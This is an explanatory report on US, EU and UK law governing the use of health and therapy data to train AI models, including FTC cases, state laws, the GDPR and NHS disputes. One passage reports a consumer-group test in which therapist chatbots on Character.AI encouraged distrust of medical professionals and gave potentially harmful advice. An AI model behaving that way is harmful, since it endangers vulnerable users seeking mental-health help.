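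The rule probably covers the Seattle woman's app if the app can also pull sleep data from her watch. A general chatbot is a harder case because nobody designed it to keep a health record, although it starts to resemble a health record when users connect their medical files to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) concludes that the amended rule reaches most health and wellness apps and almost any disclosure the user did not authorise. An app maker that passes identifiable health data to an outside company must therefore get the user's permission first or report the disclosure afterwards. The rule does much less to restrict a company that trains its own model on data it already holds, because nobody outside the company receives the data.

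The amended rule and its duties are still in force, although news reports in September 2026, such as *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach* (Johnson, 2026), could give the impression that the duties had ended. The commissioners' vote, which Johnson reported was unanimous, withdrew only a 2021 policy statement that interpreted the older version of the rule. One reason the FTC gave, in *Rescission of Policy Statement* (2026), was that the 2024 amendments had superseded the statement.

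It is less certain how vigorously the FTC will enforce the amended breach rule. Holyoak (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson*, argued that the rule "exceeds the Commission's statutory authority", and Ferguson, who joined that statement, became the FTC's chairman in 2025. In July 2026 the FTC sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it had sent customers' health information to Meta and Snap despite promising privacy. The company calls the claims "baseless", according to Hughes (2026), in *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*. The FTC announced claims under the FTC Act and a law on subscription billing but none under the breach rule, possibly for a reason specific to this company. Still, the suit shows that the current FTC will pursue broken promises about health data.

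### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Cerebral

The FTC's three best-known health cases concern advertising. All ended in settlements, so the facts below are the FTC's allegations. According to the FTC, GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, promised never to share health information with advertisers, then sent users' medications and conditions to Facebook, Google and others for years. In August 2019 it uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as heart medicines, so that Facebook could find their profiles and show them related advertisements. GoodRx agreed in 2023 to pay a $1.5 million penalty, the first under the breach rule.

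The online counselling service BetterHelp asks new customers whether they have been depressed or suicidal and what medication they take. It promised to keep the answers private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp disclosed questionnaire information, along with email and IP addresses, to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest. BetterHelp also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before so that Facebook could advertise to similar people, which brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds, and Healthcare Dive noted that the settlement did not require it to admit wrongdoing.

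Cerebral, an online mental-health provider, sent data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok through tracking tools on its website and apps. The data included names, prescriptions and medical histories. The FTC said Cerebral also mailed more than 6,000 patients postcards, without envelopes, whose wording appeared to reveal their diagnosis. In 2024 the company agreed to nearly $5.1 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, of which it had to pay only $2 million because it couldn't afford the rest. The refunds were for customers deceived by its cancellation practices, so patients received nothing specifically for the loss of their privacy.

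The orders' lasting restrictions matter more than the payments, which are small for companies of this kind. GoodRx and BetterHelp may not disclose health data for advertising, and Cerebral may not use it for most advertising. All three companies must generally get consent before disclosing health data for other purposes, and must limit how long they keep it. Cerebral must also delete most data that it doesn't need for treatment, payment or health care operations, unless customers agree to let the company keep it.

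The FTC's most relevant allegation for AI, though a less prominent one, is that GoodRx and BetterHelp let Facebook and other recipients use the health data for their own research and development. The orders require both companies to tell the recipients to delete the data. In its announcements, the FTC does not mention any models the recipients may have trained on the data in the meantime.

### Orders to delete a model

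The FTC has gone further in other cases. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight that recorded their food intake, activity and weight. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected this information without properly notifying parents and getting their consent, which federal law requires for children under 13. Children could get past the age check by claiming to be older. Under a March 2022 settlement, WW and Kurbo had to pay $1.5 million, delete the children's data, and destroy any models or algorithms developed even partly with it.

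Lawyers call this remedy *algorithmic disgorgement*. The words "in whole or in part" make it severe. A company that trained a model on a million lawful records and a thousand unlawful ones could not keep the model by deleting the thousand, because the model's weights may still reflect them. It would have to train a new model on the lawful records alone. The threat of losing a model therefore deters companies more than a fine does when the model cost far more than the fine.

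The remedy also applies outside cases involving children. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models built with photos from users the company had allegedly misled. The same reasoning would apply to a mood app that trained on diary entries after promising not to.

But the FTC has to find a violation first. An app that obtained valid consent, or never promised anything, may have done nothing that justifies deletion. An order also binds the company that agreed to it, but not someone who had already downloaded the model's weights. And because the FTC has obtained this remedy through settlements, courts have had little chance to decide whether the agency could impose it on a company that contests it. According to Dechert (2026), the FTC outlined a lighter-touch approach to AI at a hearing in April 2026, which makes ambitious new uses of the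 remedy less likely for now.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The Seattle woman has more protection than most Americans because Washington passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023. Its main duties have applied to larger businesses since March 2024 and to small ones since June 2024. The Act regulates organisations of any size that do business in Washington or aim products at people there, and it largely exempts data that HIPAA already protects.

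The Act defines *consumer health data* as personal information that a company can reasonably link to someone and that identifies the person's past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes diagnoses, medication and a precise location that suggests a visit to a clinic. The Act also covers inferences, so it deals with passive sensing more directly than any other rule in this section. If an app infers from slow typing and late nights that its user is depressed, that inference is health data even though the keystrokes were not.

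A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the consumer asked for. Sharing the data requires separate consent unless it is necessary to provide what the consumer asked for. Selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. The mood app can therefore store an entry and chart it without asking for consent. It is hard to argue that the chart requires training a general model to license to other companies, so the app's maker should ask for consent before doing that.

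Academic research can be exempt because the definition of consumer health data excludes information used for public or peer-reviewed research in the public interest. An ethics board or similar independent body must approve and monitor the research and find that its safeguards against privacy risks, including re-identification, are reasonable. A company's internal product development would not qualify.

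Washington consumers can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act, but they must prove an injury to their "business or property", and distress alone isn't enough. A user whose mood diary ends up in a training set might therefore struggle in court, as Matt Dinerstein did. The state's attorney general can also enforce the Act, without needing a plaintiff who lost money.

### Utah's law on mental-health chatbots

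A narrower 2025 Utah law regulates generative AI chatbots that hold conversations resembling confidential talks with a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe they can. It excludes tools that only play scripted material, such as guided meditations. It probably also excludes general-purpose assistants, even if a user mentions taking lithium, although this depends on how the assistant is marketed.

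The supplier may not sell or share a Utah user's identifiable health information or what the user types. It may, however, share the information with a healthcare provider who asks for it with the user's consent, or with a health plan if the user asks. The supplier may also share data with a contractor that it needs to make the chatbot work, but both must then follow HIPAA's privacy and security rules as if the supplier were a covered entity and the contractor its business associate. This matters because many small companies' chatbots run on a larger company's hosted model. The law also stops suppliers from using conversations to target most advertising.

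The law restricts selling and sharing the conversations, but it does not stop a supplier from training its own model on them. A company that keeps the transcripts in-house therefore has much more freedom than one that sends them to a university.

### The Justice Department's rule on bulk data

The federal government also restricts some of these data for reasons unrelated to the patient's privacy. A Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, aims to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The department began applying the rule in April 2025, and Sherman reported a year later that it was still in effect.

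The rule applies once a deal, or a series of deals with the same party over 12 months, covers health data on more than 10,000 people in the United States or precise location data (accurate to within 1,000 metres) from more than 1,000 devices. Health data include symptoms, psychological treatment and exercise logs. A typical wearable study would fall far below both thresholds, but a modestly successful mood app could pass them in a week.

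The rule applies even to data that are anonymised, pseudonymised, de-identified or encrypted, on the theory that a hostile government could undo the protection or learn something from patterns in the data. A hospital could therefore de-identify the records of 12,000 psychiatric patients to HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, be free under HIPAA to sell them to anyone, and still commit a federal offence by knowingly licensing them to a company in Shanghai.

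Sales and licences of this kind are forbidden. Deals with vendors, employees and investors from the six countries are allowed if the American organisation meets federal security requirements. A researcher who sends 10,001 people's notes to a model hosted by a Chinese company would probably be making a vendor deal that must meet these requirements. If she downloads the same company's weights and runs the model inside her hospital, she sends no records to anyone. An American organisation that sells or licenses bulk data to buyers in other foreign countries, such as Britain, must forbid them by contract to pass the data on to the six countries.

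The rule has no general exemption for academic research. It exempts work under a federal grant or contract, although funders such as the National Institutes of Health have their own access rules. It also exempts clinical investigations that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, and certain data that companies need to get or keep approval for a drug or device. The rule regulates commercial transactions, so the Justice Department has said that research partnerships generally fall outside it if nobody provides payment or anything else of value for the data. The rule therefore usually doesn't apply when two universities exchange data for free, but it may apply if the foreign partner pays for access.

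The related Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act restricts data brokers and has no such thresholds. The FTC enforces it but had not brought a case under it by April 2026, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026).

### Training on users' conversations

Apart from these statutes, the company's own policy mostly determines what happens to a conversation. Moen (2026) writes in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, a guide published by an app maker, that confiding in a chatbot at 3am "feels like a diary" but sends what the user says to "a company's server".

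The large chatbot companies have mostly required users to opt out if they don't want their conversations used for training. In 2025, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user changed a setting, but excluded business customers' data by default. Google's policy for its Gemini app let human reviewers read a sample of conversations, which the company kept for up to three years. Anthropic, which previously did not train on consumer conversations by default, changed its terms that August. It asked users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training, and said it would keep the conversations of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days.

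In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a separate space where users can connect medical records and wellness apps, and said it would not use conversations there to train its main models. The Seattle woman's sentence about lithium is therefore treated differently depending on whether she types it there or elsewhere in ChatGPT. The FTC can enforce these promises, but a company can usually change them for future conversations. FTC staff warned in 2024 that quietly rewriting a privacy policy to permit AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

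Mental-health platforms hold more revealing material. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* investigated Talkspace, which connects clients with therapists by text, audio and video. Its chief executive, Jon Cohen, told investors it had gathered 140 million messages and 8 billion words, and the company said it was using its data to train a chatbot. Its privacy policy allows it to use clients' communications to "develop new products". Residents of the European Union can opt out of certain uses, but Americans cannot, although they can ask Talkspace to delete their data. In the policy, Talkspace advises anyone uncomfortable with its practices not to use the service.

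Talkspace's chatbot, Tee, appeared in June 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Millions turn to AI chatbots for mental health advice* reports that Talkspace built it on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Talkspace says it anonymises the data and complies with HIPAA. If the data count as de-identified, HIPAA would not restrict the training.

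Other companies reveal less. Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, advertises AI "trained on high-quality data", but clients can't tell from that phrase whether the data includes their own sessions. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that mental-health professionals are increasingly concerned that platforms such as Alma, Grow and Rula are collecting transcripts and session notes that could lead to more AI therapy.

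Cohen argues for training on therapy data on the grounds that people already confide in chatbots, which "were never built for it", as he told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He says a safe chatbot must recognise delusions and distorted thinking, and bring in a professional when needed. His argument has some merit, because therapy messages contain millions of examples of how frightened people write, while textbooks contain few.

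Critics of the industry provide some of the best evidence for Cohen's diagnosis. *No license required* (2026), by U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America, tested five therapist characters on Character.AI, a platform for companion chatbots. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals and gave potentially harmful advice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026). However, this test cannot show that training on clients' messages produces a good chatbot.

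The critics object mainly to how the companies get the data, an objection that applies even if the anonymisation is perfect. Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and bioethicist at Berkeley, told Proof News that therapists learn to explain what a patient is consenting to, whereas users of an app "just click it". Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded an advocacy group for therapists, said that a therapist normally writes only a few sentences about a session, while Talkspace keeps every word.

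Courts can order the release of messages that clients send to therapists through an app. Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner, used Talkspace after losing her job late in pregnancy, and later sued her former employer for discrimination. Her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then obtained a court order for her records and produced every message she had typed to the therapist about her marriage, money and self-esteem. She lost because the judge found too little support for her claim. The case did not involve AI, and removing her name from a training set would not have helped, because the order covered the original messages. Keeping fewer transcripts would reduce this risk, but companies that want to train models on them have a reason to keep more.

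Talkspace could strengthen its argument by comparing Tee with a version built without clients' messages. If the two were equally safe, it would be hard to justify using the messages.

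## What do European and British law require?

If the woman with the mood app lived in Rotterdam instead of Seattle, the GDPR would protect the words "Stopped the lithium" because they are about her health, whether she got the app from her psychiatrist or from an app store. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since 2018. The clinic, the app's maker and a university must all follow it, as must an American company that tracks the behaviour of people in the EU.

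The GDPR defines *data concerning health* broadly, as personal data that relate to someone's physical or mental health and reveal something about their health status. The definition includes the care a person receives, so a list of appointments with a psychiatrist is health data even if nobody recorded a diagnosis.

### Article 6 and Article 9

Anyone who processes personal data, which includes storing them and training a model on them, needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. One is consent, but a public university can often rely instead on performing a task in the public interest, and a company on its *legitimate interests*, as long as the interests of the people in the data don't outweigh them.

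Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of certain sensitive kinds of data, including health data, unless one of its listed exceptions applies. A hospital in Utrecht that wants to train a suicide-risk model on old psychiatric notes therefore needs such an exception as well as a legal basis.

The exception for providing care covers a psychiatrist who asks a model to summarise a note. Using it to justify training a model raises the same doubts as calling training "health care operations" under HIPAA. For training, the hospital can realistically rely only on explicit consent from each patient or the exception for scientific research.

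The research exception must be based on EU or national law, so its terms vary by country. Dutch law allows the research if it serves a public interest, if asking for explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and if safeguards protect the patients' privacy. German federal law instead requires that the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the patients'. Countries may also add their own conditions for health data, so a model trained on notes from five countries may have to satisfy five sets of rules.

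Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to use no more data than they need, to pseudonymise them where the research allows it, and to work without identifiable data if they can. In exchange, the GDPR relaxes several other duties. It treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. Researchers who got the data from a hospital need not notify every patient if that would take disproportionate effort, and they can refuse to erase a record if erasing it would seriously impair the study. The GDPR counts technological development and privately funded work as research, but routine product improvement does not qualify just because a company calls it research.

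If the Utrecht hospital sends notes to a hosted model, the host is normally its *processor*, which may act only on the hospital's instructions. A host that trains its own general model on the notes becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis and exception for it. If the host is outside the EU, the hospital also needs a lawful ground for the transfer.

### When a guess counts as health data

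The definition of health data is hard to apply to passive sensing because a phone records movements and keystrokes, not illnesses. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has taken a broad view of inferences in three cases.

In 2022 the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that made the heads of publicly funded bodies publish declarations of interests, which named their partners. The Court held that Article 9 applied because readers could deduce sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive in itself. In a 2023 dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court added that Article 9's ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that the order details of customers who bought non-prescription medicines from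 a German pharmacy through Amazon were health data, even though some of them may have been buying for somebody else.

A depression score that an app computes from phone use is therefore health data, even though the score is only a probability and may be wrong.

The raw data are harder to classify. A company that collects locations and typing speeds to compute the depression score can hardly argue that they reveal nothing about health. But a map service might hold the same locations and never look for signs of depression in them. The Court's remark that the company's aim is irrelevant suggests that even the map service's data could be sensitive. On that reading, Article 9 would cover nearly everything, because models can now infer something about health from almost any record of behaviour. The Court hasn't said when sensor data count as health data, so researchers would be wise to treat the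 raw data from a sensing study as health data from the start.

### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Pseudonymised data are still personal data for whoever holds the key that links them to people. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology.

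Lawyers long disagreed about whose means of identifying people count. If a hospital replaces names with codes, keeps the key and sends the coded file to a university, the hospital can identify every patient, but the university may be unable to identify anyone. The Court answered the question in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

After Banco Popular Español collapsed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB invited comments and replaced the commenters' names with random codes. Only the SRB could link the codes back to names, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then passed comments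 to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the commenters. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS decided against the SRB. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, but the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal "in all cases and for every person" (quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*). Their status depends on whether the particular recipient could identify the people by means it is reasonably likely to use. This did not excuse the agency, because an organisation that collects people's data must still tell them who the recipients will be, even if those recipients can't identify anyone (De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice clarifies the notion of 'personal data'*).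 The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the ruling also guides private companies because that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does (Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*).

If the Utrecht hospital sends coded records to a university in Leuven and keeps the key, it is still handling personal data. It therefore needs its legal basis and its exception, and must address the duty to inform patients. The university may be outside the GDPR. Mondaq's *It's Nothing Personal* describes this as a departure from the earlier assumption that coded data are personal whenever anybody holds the key. This change could make AI training on European records considerably easier.

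The university has a good argument if it receives a table of diagnosis codes and ages, but a much weaker one if it receives free text, because a note about a brother who hit his mother at Easter may be enough to identify the family without a key. A company that already holds millions of people's location histories also has a weaker argument than a small laboratory with the same file. If the university publishes the file, it has to consider what everyone who downloads it could do with it.

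HIPAA's Safe Harbor depends mainly on which identifiers the data contain, while European law also considers whether the holder can identify anyone. A hospital in Boston that removes the 18 listed identifiers has de-identified the data, even if it keeps a code for tracing each patient, and the data have the same status for almost any recipient. For a hospital in Utrecht, the same file is still personal data as long as the hospital can trace the patients. European law can also be less strict than Safe Harbor. Records with exact admission dates fail Safe Harbor, but they may not be personal data for a European recipient who can't identify anyone from them. HIPAA's other standard, Expert Determination, is closer to the European approach because the expert considers who will receive the data.

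A hospital can quickly check its records against the American list. The European test catches risks that a list misses, but the hospital can be less certain of the result, which can change when the recipient buys another dataset.

### The European Health Data Space

A researcher who wants psychiatric records from Denmark, Spain and Poland must now approach institutions in each country and satisfy its rules. Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, will replace much of this process with permits. In Finland, an authority called Findata has run a similar system since 2020.

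Each country will have a *health data access body*. A university or company will apply to it, describing the data it wants, its purpose and its safeguards. The body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. If it grants a permit, the organisations that hold the data must supply them. These include hospitals, insurers, disease registries and the makers of wellness apps. Individuals and businesses with fewer than ten staff are exempt unless national law includes them, so most therapists in private practice will not have to hand over notes.

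The regulation lists the purposes for which a body can issue a permit, such as public health, official statistics, teaching and scientific research. It expressly counts the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms, including AI systems, as research that can qualify. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR has a provision this clear. The new regulation also provides the exception that Article 9 of the GDPR requires, although the applicant still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

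Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people in it, for example by refusing someone a job or charging them more for insurance. It is also forbidden to use the data for advertising or to develop harmful products, including tobacco and anything designed to create addiction. A companion chatbot tuned to keep lonely users talking might fall into that last category.

Applicants will get anonymised data unless they show that they need pseudonymised data. Either way, they must not try to identify anyone, and they must work in what the regulation calls a "secure processing environment". This is a type of *secure research environment*, a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away. The regulation lets them take out only anonymous results. Whether a trained model counts as an anonymous result depends on what it has memorised.

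Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out does not affect permits already granted, so researchers training a model under such a permit could keep using the patient's record. National law may override the opt-out for certain important public purposes, under strict conditions.

Researchers cannot yet benefit from these provisions. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, including those for health records and data from wellness apps. The rules for data from research cohorts and data on behavioural influences on health, which matter a good deal for psychiatry, apply from March 2031.

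### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to rewrite parts of the GDPR. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) describes two proposals, one on data and cybersecurity and one on the EU's AI Act. Governments gave the AI Act proposal final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The data proposal, which would change the rules in this section, is not law.

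The Commission wanted to define personal data from the recipient's point of view. As Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* summarises the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person. The EU's data protection regulators thought this went further than the similar-sounding SRB judgment. In a February 2026 opinion, summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they warned that the change would narrow the concept of personal data more than the case law does and might tempt companies to look for loopholes.

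The Council, which represents member states' governments, was not persuaded either. Its negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026, would keep the existing definition but include part of the Commission's idea in a new article on pseudonymisation (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people in them. The data would become personal again if that party passed them to someone who can identify those people. A company that processes data on another's behalf, as many model hosts do, would always remain under the GDPR.

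The Council also wants the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. The exception for health data is much narrower. Cornelißen reports that a training set could contain such data only incidentally, not through deliberate collection. A company that found health data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

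This exception could cover a developer who gathers millions of web pages to train a general chatbot and incidentally collects some forum posts about lithium. A company that buys therapy transcripts to build a therapy chatbot would still need consent or the research exception.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues that companies' interests would almost automatically prevail, and that the promised safeguards, such as the right to object, already exist. Its point about the safeguards is strong. But its claim that companies could use all their data "with virtually no restrictions" conflicts with the Council's terms for health data, and Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the requirement to weigh companies' interests against people's rights.

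Researchers may gain more from a less noticed part of the package, the definition of scientific research. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council supports a definition based on principles, with exemptions from certain duties. An earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), allowed research results to serve commercial purposes as long as the researchers work independently.

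Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Ströbele Romero found that opposing groups in Parliament still disagreed widely in October (*EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the current GDPR and the SRB judgment apply, and a hospital shouldn't plan a project around the proposals.

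### Britain's duty of confidentiality

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so a British researcher also needs a legal basis and an exception for health data. British courts may take the SRB judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

The *duty of confidentiality*, which judges developed through court decisions, also protects patient records. A doctor who learns something in confidence may not normally disclose it without the patient's consent, a legal requirement or permission, or an overriding public interest. Patients implicitly consent to a psychiatrist discussing them with the ward's nurses, because they expect that, but they don't implicitly consent to a software developer reading their notes.

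The duty also continues after a patient dies, whereas the GDPR protects only living people. In suicide research, the most important records are often those of people who have died.

Anonymising records can satisfy the duty of confidence. In 1999 the Court of Appeal ruled that pharmacists would not breach patients' confidence by selling anonymised prescription data to a company, because the patients' privacy was not at risk. If researchers need identifiable records and can't practicably get consent, they can ask for approval under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which covers England and Wales. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, which includes lay members, examines whether the work has a medical purpose in the public interest and whether consent or anonymised data would do instead. It then advises the Health Research Authority, which decides.

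Approval lifts the duty of confidentiality for that project, but researchers must still comply with data protection law. It resembles an ethics board's waiver under HIPAA, except that a national body makes the decision instead of a committee that may belong to the researcher's own university. In England, researchers must normally also exclude patients who have registered a national opt-out, though the opt-out does not apply to properly anonymised data.

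The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed data protection law but left this system in place. Most of the relevant changes took effect in February 2026. The Act defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not, so a company developing a depression detector may qualify. People can now consent to an area of research when researchers can't yet specify every purpose, provided the consent meets recognised ethical standards. Researchers reusing data they collected themselves need not notify everyone again if that would take disproportionate effort.

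The Act is more favourable to AI companies than the old wording was, but the duty of confidentiality still restricts their access to NHS psychiatric notes.

### A psychiatric database with patients in charge of access

South London and Maudsley, an NHS trust that provides mental-health care in four London boroughs, has let researchers study its records since 2008 through a system called CRIS (Clinical Record Interactive Search). Software copies the electronic records of several hundred thousand patients, including clinicians' notes and coded diagnoses. It replaces the patients' identities with codes and masks names and other identifiers in the text.

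Patients do not consent individually, but they can opt out. An ethics board approved the database as a whole, and a committee led by a patient reviews each proposed project. A team that wants to train a model to find signs of self-harm in notes has to explain the purpose of the work to this committee. Approved researchers need a formal link to the trust. They work on its network, and their searches are recorded.

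CRIS has supported hundreds of published studies, so patient oversight doesn't have to stop psychiatric research. Other English mental-health trusts have set up versions of the system. But this oversight depends on local conditions, in which one trust holds the records, knows the researchers and can refuse them access, and a committee of patients can review each project. A national dataset covering everyone in England is much harder to govern this way.

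### The Foresight dispute

Foresight is a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word in a sentence. Researchers at King's College London had trained an earlier, smaller version partly on South London and Maudsley's records. For the national pilot, they and colleagues at University College London used de-identified NHS data on about 57 million people in England. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that they built the pilot model on Llama 2, a model Meta had released for others to use.

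The data included records that general practitioners (GPs) had supplied for research on Covid-19. Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns* reports that in May 2025 a joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that both bodies said they had not known NHS England was using the Covid-19 data to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the data protection regulator. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records. Kamila Hawthorne, the college's chair, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that "we want to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project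 that June.

In defence of Foresight, NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the project aims to predict health outcomes after the pandemic, which would connect it to the purpose for which GPs gave the data. The researchers trained the model inside NHS England's secure environment, on data without names or addresses. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, from the NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH, argues that the model could show where early treatment might save lives. A dataset of almost the whole population also includes people with rare conditions, whom smaller studies tend to miss.

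The campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the regulator in July 2025 that NHS England could not show it had followed its own decision-making procedures. The group also said the public register of data uses had only one line, from 2020, which did not describe Foresight. Ball also reported experts' warnings that records can identify people even without names.

NHS England's answer deals with privacy better than it deals with purpose. The secure environment makes a leak less likely, but it doesn't make a general model of people's medical futures count as Covid-19 research. The model is relevant to the pandemic, but only rather weakly, since it could also predict a first episode of psychosis or a broken hip. Under HIPAA, the purpose would hardly matter once the data were de-identified. In Britain it matters because GPs supplied the records on stated terms, and because coded records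 are still personal data for an organisation that can trace them back to patients. The doctors' bodies were therefore right to ask for the legal basis, though their objection doesn't prove there was none.

NHS England's undated page on Foresight lists the project as "currently paused". Relations with GPs have since worsened for other reasons. *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that in May 2026, during a dispute over GPs' contracts, the BMA urged GPs not to share any patient data outside their practices.

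## Did the people in the data agree to AI research?

In the dispute over Foresight, doctors and NHS England disagreed about the terms on which GPs had supplied the records. Nobody had asked the 57 million patients for consent. Research ethics normally starts from the principle that people decide whether to take part in a study, but the rules make so many exceptions for existing records that AI researchers often don't need consent.

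### Specific, broad and renewed consent

With *specific consent*, a person agrees to one study that the researchers have described. A student might agree to wear a tracker for ten weeks so that psychologists at her university can study sleep and exam stress. If someone later wants to use her data to build a commercial depression detector, they have to ask her again or find an exception.

*Broad consent* covers future studies that nobody has designed yet, within stated limits such as "mental-health research by universities and hospitals". Researchers don't have to trace people years later to ask for consent again, but participants can't weigh the risks of each study when they agree.

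With *renewed consent*, researchers ask participants for permission before each new use of their data. This gives participants the most control, but it requires keeping their contact details linked to their data, which is a privacy risk. Some people will also stop answering.

People disagree about how often researchers should ask for consent. *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, published in 2026, surveyed 1,510 people in Britain, most of them already in long-running health studies. About 39% thought one consent at the start was enough, 41.7% wanted a chance to refuse each time, and only 5.4% saw no need for researchers to ask. Heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* also disagreed about AI. One "could not care less", while others wanted to consent every time AI analysed their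 data.

### When the Common Rule requires consent

The *Common Rule* is the US federal rule on research with people. It dates from 1991, and a revised version has applied since January 2019. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or support, so it usually doesn't apply to a start-up that funds its own research.

The rule protects "human subjects", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines as living people whom a researcher interacts with to get data, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows or can "readily" find out whose it is.

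Psychologists who give students trackers are interacting with them, so they normally need the students' consent, even if they remove the names before analysing the data. Suppose they then send a coded file to a computer scientist who only reuses the data, and agree never to give her the key. Under 2018 guidance from HHS, her research doesn't involve human subjects if she can't readily identify the students, so the Common Rule doesn't require her to get their consent or an ethics board's approval. If she unexpectedly works out who one of them is, her project may become research on human subjects.

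The Common Rule also exempts much research on identifiable records. This includes secondary research on publicly available information, which could include a forum post about lithium, and the use of health records for research that HIPAA already regulates. A hospital's psychiatric notes therefore usually fall under HIPAA's rules on authorisation and waivers instead.

An ethics board can waive consent for the remaining research on grounds similar to HIPAA's, as long as the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. In July 2022, an HHS advisory committee thought that such AI research would very likely qualify for a waiver.

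The Common Rule has its own version of broad consent. Researchers must describe the types of future research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them. They must also warn participants that, had they known the details, they might have refused some of the studies. If someone refuses broad consent, no review board can later waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable data. A hospital that never asks can still seek a waiver, which gives it a reason not to ask. Refusal also offers little protection once the hospital removes the identifiers, because the rule doesn't cover research on non-identifiable data.

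Researchers who collect identifiable data under specific consent must tell participants whether they might later remove the identifiers and share the data without asking again, but they don't have to mention AI. The rule's provision on disclosing possible commercial profit applies only to biological samples, so it doesn't require researchers to tell participants that a company could profit from their phone data.

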